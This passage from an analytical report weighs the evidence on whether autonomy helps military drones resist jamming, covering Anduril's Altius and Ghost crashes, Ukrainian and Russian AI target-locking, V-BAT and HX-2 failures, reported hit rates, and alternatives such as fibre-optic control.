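Neither side can state a reliability rate. Two crashes in 2,000 flight hours would be a rate of 0.1 percent if the average Altius flight lasted one hour (2,000 flights), or 0.4 percent if it lasted four hours (500 flights). But Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed, and if there had been 50 crashes, those rates would be 2.5 and 10 percent. Flight hours are also a poor measure for a drone that springs open in mid-air, because much of the danger comes in the first few seconds. The number of launches and how many of them failed would be far more useful.

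### Why the crashes are not evidence about jamming

None of the published accounts attributes these failures to jamming. Anduril traced the Hohenfels crash to a rotor and the boats' failure to software. The cause at Eglin is unknown, but losing a signal would not normally make a drone dive immediately after release. These drone crashes make it more plausible that mechanical or software problems caused some of the crashes SBU soldiers reported.

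Matthey told DefenseScoop that nobody had taken the terrain into account at the exercise in Germany, and that the wooded hills limited every drone whose radio needed a line of sight. He was talking about all the brigade's drones, but his remark supports the claim by Reuters' source that terrain had disrupted Ghost flights in Ukraine.

Anduril says Ghost X met performance standards in US government electronic warfare tests, and this is the only part of the record that directly concerns jamming. Judging the claim requires knowing which signals the testers jammed, how strongly and from what distance, and whether the drone completed its mission, since a drone that lands safely after losing its link could pass some tests and fail others.

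### What buyers have ordered

On the day of the Eglin demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, under a contract for "testing, training and supportability". Officials must have prepared the order before they could know the result, so it is not evidence of how the Pentagon judged the demonstration or the crashes. A repeat purchase does suggest that earlier experience had not deterred the Pentagon, but drones for testing and training do not have to be ready for combat.

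Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones in 2025. Luckey travelled there in August to deliver the first batch of Altius drones. The army declined to comment on how the drones performed. Taiwan faces a possible Chinese invasion and can buy weapons from few countries, so it may reasonably accept a drone with known faults if the alternative is a long wait.

The Army's selection of Ghost X in September 2024 is stronger evidence of performance, because SatNews (2024) reports that it followed a competition with flight tests of the aircraft and its payload. But winning means only that the drone did well against the other entrants on the Army's criteria, which may have included price and delivery time.

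The largest agreement, a ten-year contract that the Army signed with Anduril in March 2026, has the least to do with either drone. Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (2026) reports that it "could reach $20 billion". That figure is a ceiling on future orders. Robotics Press' *U.S. Northern Command says it thwarted a drone threat* describes Lattice as the core of the contract and reports an $87 million order three days later for software to coordinate defences against drones. That order was worth less than half a percent of the ceiling and included neither Altius nor Ghost X.

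## Whether autonomy overcomes jamming: evidence from other drones in Ukraine

A jammer can only disrupt signals that a drone needs, so a drone that navigates and completes its attack on its own should keep working when its radio signals fail. Tseng (2024), the president of the American drone maker Shield AI, told Congress that his company's software lets drones "execute a mission without GPS, communications, or remote pilots". Two months earlier, Luckey had made a similar case for Altius in the NPR interview that Michigan Public carried, saying that the "autonomy onboard is really what sets it apart". Anduril has also promoted autonomy as a way to save labour. Schimpf (2023), in *Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence*, told Congress that manually piloted drones need crews of a dozen, and did not mention jamming.

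The argument holds only for a drone that has both abilities. Such a drone relies more on its camera, so cloud, darkness or camouflage can still defeat it. Autonomy also does not help if the motor fails to start.

### Target-locking in mid-2025

In June 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. The most advanced function at the front was target-locking. An operator finds the target, and the software stores its image and steers the drone towards it, even if the target moves or the control link drops. The link therefore has to last until the operator has found a target.

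Russia introduced target-locking on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in 2023, with mixed results. In footage from January 2024, one Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Ukraine demonstrated its own version that March. More than a year later, a Ukrainian manufacturer that had been testing such drones for almost two years still called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said it normally worked on longer-range winged drones, but soldiers struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target. It said the small drones also had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise anything 500 metres away. Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the system his unit tested did badly against vehicles on uneven ground.

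The head of another Ukrainian drone company said that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so drones had trouble staying connected after launch. Target-locking can't help a drone that loses its link before an operator has selected a target, because the drone then has to navigate and search on its own.

Drones that navigate and select targets without an operator were still being tested. Russian forces were reportedly testing a new type that navigates by terrain and selects targets without an operator's approval, launching 30 to 50 a day in groups of two to six. A Ukrainian start-up had just reported the first autonomous missions of GOGOL-M, a "mothership" that carries two small attack drones up to 300 km. Stepanenko said it was unclear how effective these systems were. She attributed Ukraine's slow progress to shortages of money, computing power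 and AI specialists, and to more immediate needs at the front. CSIS also found that AI was improving separate functions, such as tracking, but that drones did not typically find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

### Wider use in 2026

Stepanenko's finding about scale is now out of date. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance. The Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, has a range of more than 200 km and an optical system for detecting, tracking and attacking targets. An army is unlikely to keep launching a weapon at that pace if it rarely works, so this is fairly good evidence that the Hornet is useful. But the source was unnamed, and Janes' report does not include a hit rate.

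Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025, on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers by video feed. Longer-range winged drones followed in 2026. The newsletter argues that AI targeting "largely solved" the problem of jamming.

The software's part in an attack can be very short. Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *The Fourth Law* describes a module called TFL-1, which takes over for the last 500 metres, or 18 seconds at 100 km/h, after the operator has picked a target. This helps when a jammer is beside the target, but the pilot still needs a working link for the rest of the flight.

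Navigation by camera covers more of the flight. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), a Ukrainian ministry describes drones that combine it with software that controls the final approach. The combination is meant to keep a drone on course when it loses both satellite navigation and its control link. The ministry explains how the system works but not how often it succeeds.

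Ukraine also uses AI guidance to intercept drones. According to a New York Times story that Low (2026) reposted in June, interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November. A Shahed against the sky is probably easier to recognise than a camouflaged truck in a wood, so success in the air may not carry over to ground targets.

Few hit rates are available. In 2024 Ukrainian officials told Reuters about new drones that used computer vision to cope with jamming. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed official put the hit rate of manually controlled drones at 30 to 50 percent that summer. The best recent figure from a named soldier is in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), where Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant, said that the HF-1, an attack drone from the German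 company Helsing, had hit more than 50 percent of its targets around Pokrovsk.

| Drones | Hit rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Many drones early in the war | 10–15% | Anduril, through Chomsky |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | CSIS |
| Manually controlled drones, summer 2024 | 30–50% | Unnamed Ukrainian official, through GZERO Media |
| HF-1 near Pokrovsk, reported in July 2026 | Over 50% | Karpyuk, through DW |

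The HF-1 is about five times as good as manual drones if they hit 10 percent of the time, but hardly better if they hit 50 percent of the time. DW also did not report how much of each HF-1 flight the software controlled. None of these figures comes from a fair test, which would compare the same drone with the software on and off, against the same kinds of targets and under the same jamming.

Individual stories can't establish a hit rate. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters there was "absolutely no way" he would have hit an apparent tank 20 km away without AI guidance. He is in a good position to judge that flight, but he was describing a success, and a hit rate must also count the flights that failed.

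### V-BAT and HX-2

Shield AI's V-BAT shows why resistance to jamming should be judged separately from mechanical reliability. The reconnaissance drone, which takes off vertically and costs about $1 million, won praise in 2024 for flying through Russian jamming in Ukraine. In 2026, Jeans reported in the Reuters investigation *Drone crashes and severed fingers* that crashes in testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet within 18 months, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. Shield AI paused flights for several weeks in February 2026 to look for the causes.

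Shield AI defended V-BAT's record, saying the drone had flown 18,000 hours since 2019 and customers had had only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025. The 50 crashes involved a different fleet, so they don't contradict the figure of 10, and a company may take risks with its own test aircraft that customers would avoid. The flight hours are less reassuring, because even if V-BAT had flown all 18,000 in those 18 months, 50 crashes would mean one every 360 hours.

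These crashes happened far from Russian jammers. The 2024 praise could therefore be fully deserved and V-BAT could still be an unreliable aircraft.

Jeans also reports that Jacob Miller, a former product manager, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that Shield AI had told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. The company says his claims lack merit. Whether or not he is right, someone watching from the ground can't easily tell whether a person or software is flying a drone, so a demonstration is weak evidence of autonomy unless the buyer also sees the control data.

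Early in 2026 the newspaper Die Welt, citing Ukrainian soldiers, reported that many of Helsing's HX-2 drones, the successors to the HF-1, had been unfit to fly or had crashed shortly after take-off in 2025, and that few had hit their targets. Helsing rejected the reports and called the first results of its front-line tests "encouraging".

A DW reporter then watched a crew use the drone near Pokrovsk. The motor failed to start on the first attempt, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. It took off on a later attempt, but the sky clouded over, the pilot struggled to navigate and the crew abandoned the flight. On the next deployment, which the reporter did not attend, the crew hit a truck and recorded the strike on video. The soldiers attributed the success to better weather.

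The HX-2 can identify a target by itself and continue alone once the pilot confirms it, although it can't tell whether the target has already been destroyed. But the crew's commander, call sign Black, said it is vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones. His account suggests that "largely solved" is too strong. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment and that it was still adapting them to Russian jamming. It did not answer a question about their hit rate. As of July 2026, the HX-2 was still under development, with at least one recorded hit and some faults that its crews would not discuss publicly.

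Suppose 75 percent of a maker's drones launch and fly properly, and 40 percent of those get through the jamming and hit. The overall hit rate is 30 percent (0.75 × 0.40). Perfect autonomy could raise it to 75 percent at most, because a quarter of the drones would still fail to launch or fly properly. If every drone launched and flew properly with the same software, the hit rate would rise only to 40 percent.

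### Other answers to jamming

The simplest alternative is to control the drone through a cable. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass fibre that carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot sees the target until impact and can steer by sight, without recognition software or satellites. According to Stepanenko, both armies turned to these drones while target-locking was slow to mature, and Russia's gave Ukraine serious trouble from mid-2024. The fibre can snag or break, and the drone must carry all of it, which limits its range and would make a cable useless for an Altius flying 440 km.

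Better antennas keep the radio link working for longer. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones learned to shrug off Russian jamming* describes a new antenna with several receiving elements for the Vampire, a heavy Ukrainian bomber drone with six rotors. Such an antenna compares the signals reaching each element and can largely cancel those from a jammer's direction, though enough jammers in different directions can overwhelm it. The Vampire then navigates by matching the terrain below to a stored route. A spokesperson for Skyfall, its maker, called the drone "completely resistant to Russian electronic warfare", which the article treats as an exaggeration. An upgraded Vampire recently bombed a Russian jamming vehicle, but the article does not report whether the vehicle was transmitting.

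Russia has improved its guided bombs in a similar way. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and that researchers credit upgraded satellite navigation. A better receiver may be enough for a bomb that glides to fixed coordinates, because it has no control link to lose and doesn't need to recognise its target, but an attack drone hunting vehicles needs more.

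Ukrainian makers also rely on cheap drones that they can revise within weeks. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies military technology at the Hoover Institution, told NPR that a weapon that is hard to modify loses much of its value "in a very short period of time". If each version works for the four weeks Schimpf quoted and a new one arrives every twelve, soldiers have a working drone only a third of the time. Foreign companies can revise their drones too. Karpyuk said the HF-1 also performed poorly at first and that Helsing improved it after soldiers complained.

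Autonomous drones need the same constant revision. Brose, now Anduril's president as well as its chief strategy officer, called autonomous systems "by nature very finicky" in *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, an interview with Douthat (2026). He said that they perceive each new environment differently and need some retraining for it. "There's no points for being autonomous," he added, only for being effective. His claim is more modest than Luckey's in 2024 and fits the evidence better.

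### Ukraine's 96 percent share

Ukrainian manufacturers probably made about 96 percent of the drones sent to the front in 2024, but that share is weak evidence of quality, including whether local drones coped better with jamming than Western ones. Reuters quoted Fedorov as saying that 96 percent of the million drones sent that year were Ukrainian-made. Rustem Umerov, then the defence minister, put the share at 96.2 percent in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones made up over 96% of UAVs military used in 2024* (2024).

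Small FPV drones make up most of the count. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Defence has delivered over 1.2 million drones* (2024), the deliveries in the first 11 months of that year included about 45,000 reconnaissance drones and 6,000 long-range attack drones, together about 4 percent of the total. Many of these were Ukrainian, but even if all of them had been foreign and all the other drones Ukrainian, the Ukrainian share would still have been about 96 percent. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the overall share about the types of drone that Anduril makes.

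An American drone can be in heavy use and still make up a small share of the count. At the pace Janes reported, Ukraine would use about 40,000 Hornets in a year, or roughly 3 percent of the drones the ministry expected to deliver in 2024. Price and foreign aid also affect market share. A Ukrainian unit may choose a local FPV drone because it can afford hundreds of them, even if each one is easier to jam.

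### What Anduril's case adds

It is unknown which autonomous functions the early Ghost and Altius drones had in Ukraine, or whether soldiers used those functions. The drones' trouble could therefore have come from too little autonomy, autonomy that failed, or something else.

Too little autonomy most likely explains Ghost's problems. According to Reuters' source, satellite jamming could disrupt its flight plans, and camera navigation came only later, as an option on Ghost X. Early Altius drones may have lacked autonomy at a different point in the flight, if they lost their link before an operator approved the strike.

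But the SBU gave up on Altius in 2024, the year Luckey praised its autonomy to NPR. If the SBU's drones had the targeting software he described, losing the control link should not have made them miss so often. For them to miss, the software would have had to navigate wrongly, choose the wrong object or lose track of the right one, as the Lancet-3 did when it hit the debris. Brose's remark about retraining makes such errors more plausible, since software that Anduril had developed largely on American test ranges might have worked less well in Ukrainian fields and against Russian camouflage. However, Luckey described the software while showing a reporter around Anduril's headquarters, and the drones that reached Ukraine in 2023 may have had an older version.

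The crashes are the best reason to think that some failures had nothing to do with autonomy. V-BATs crashed in large numbers without any Russian jamming, an HX-2's motor failed on the launcher, and two Altius drones crashed at Eglin. A drone that crashes soon after launch doesn't fly long enough to test its target recognition.

Each of these explanations could be true of some flights. Flight logs could show which one applies if they recorded when each drone lost its link and its position, and whether its software had locked onto a target by then. A miss after a correct lock would suggest that the software was at fault. A drone that was still waiting for an operator's approval had too little autonomy to finish the attack.
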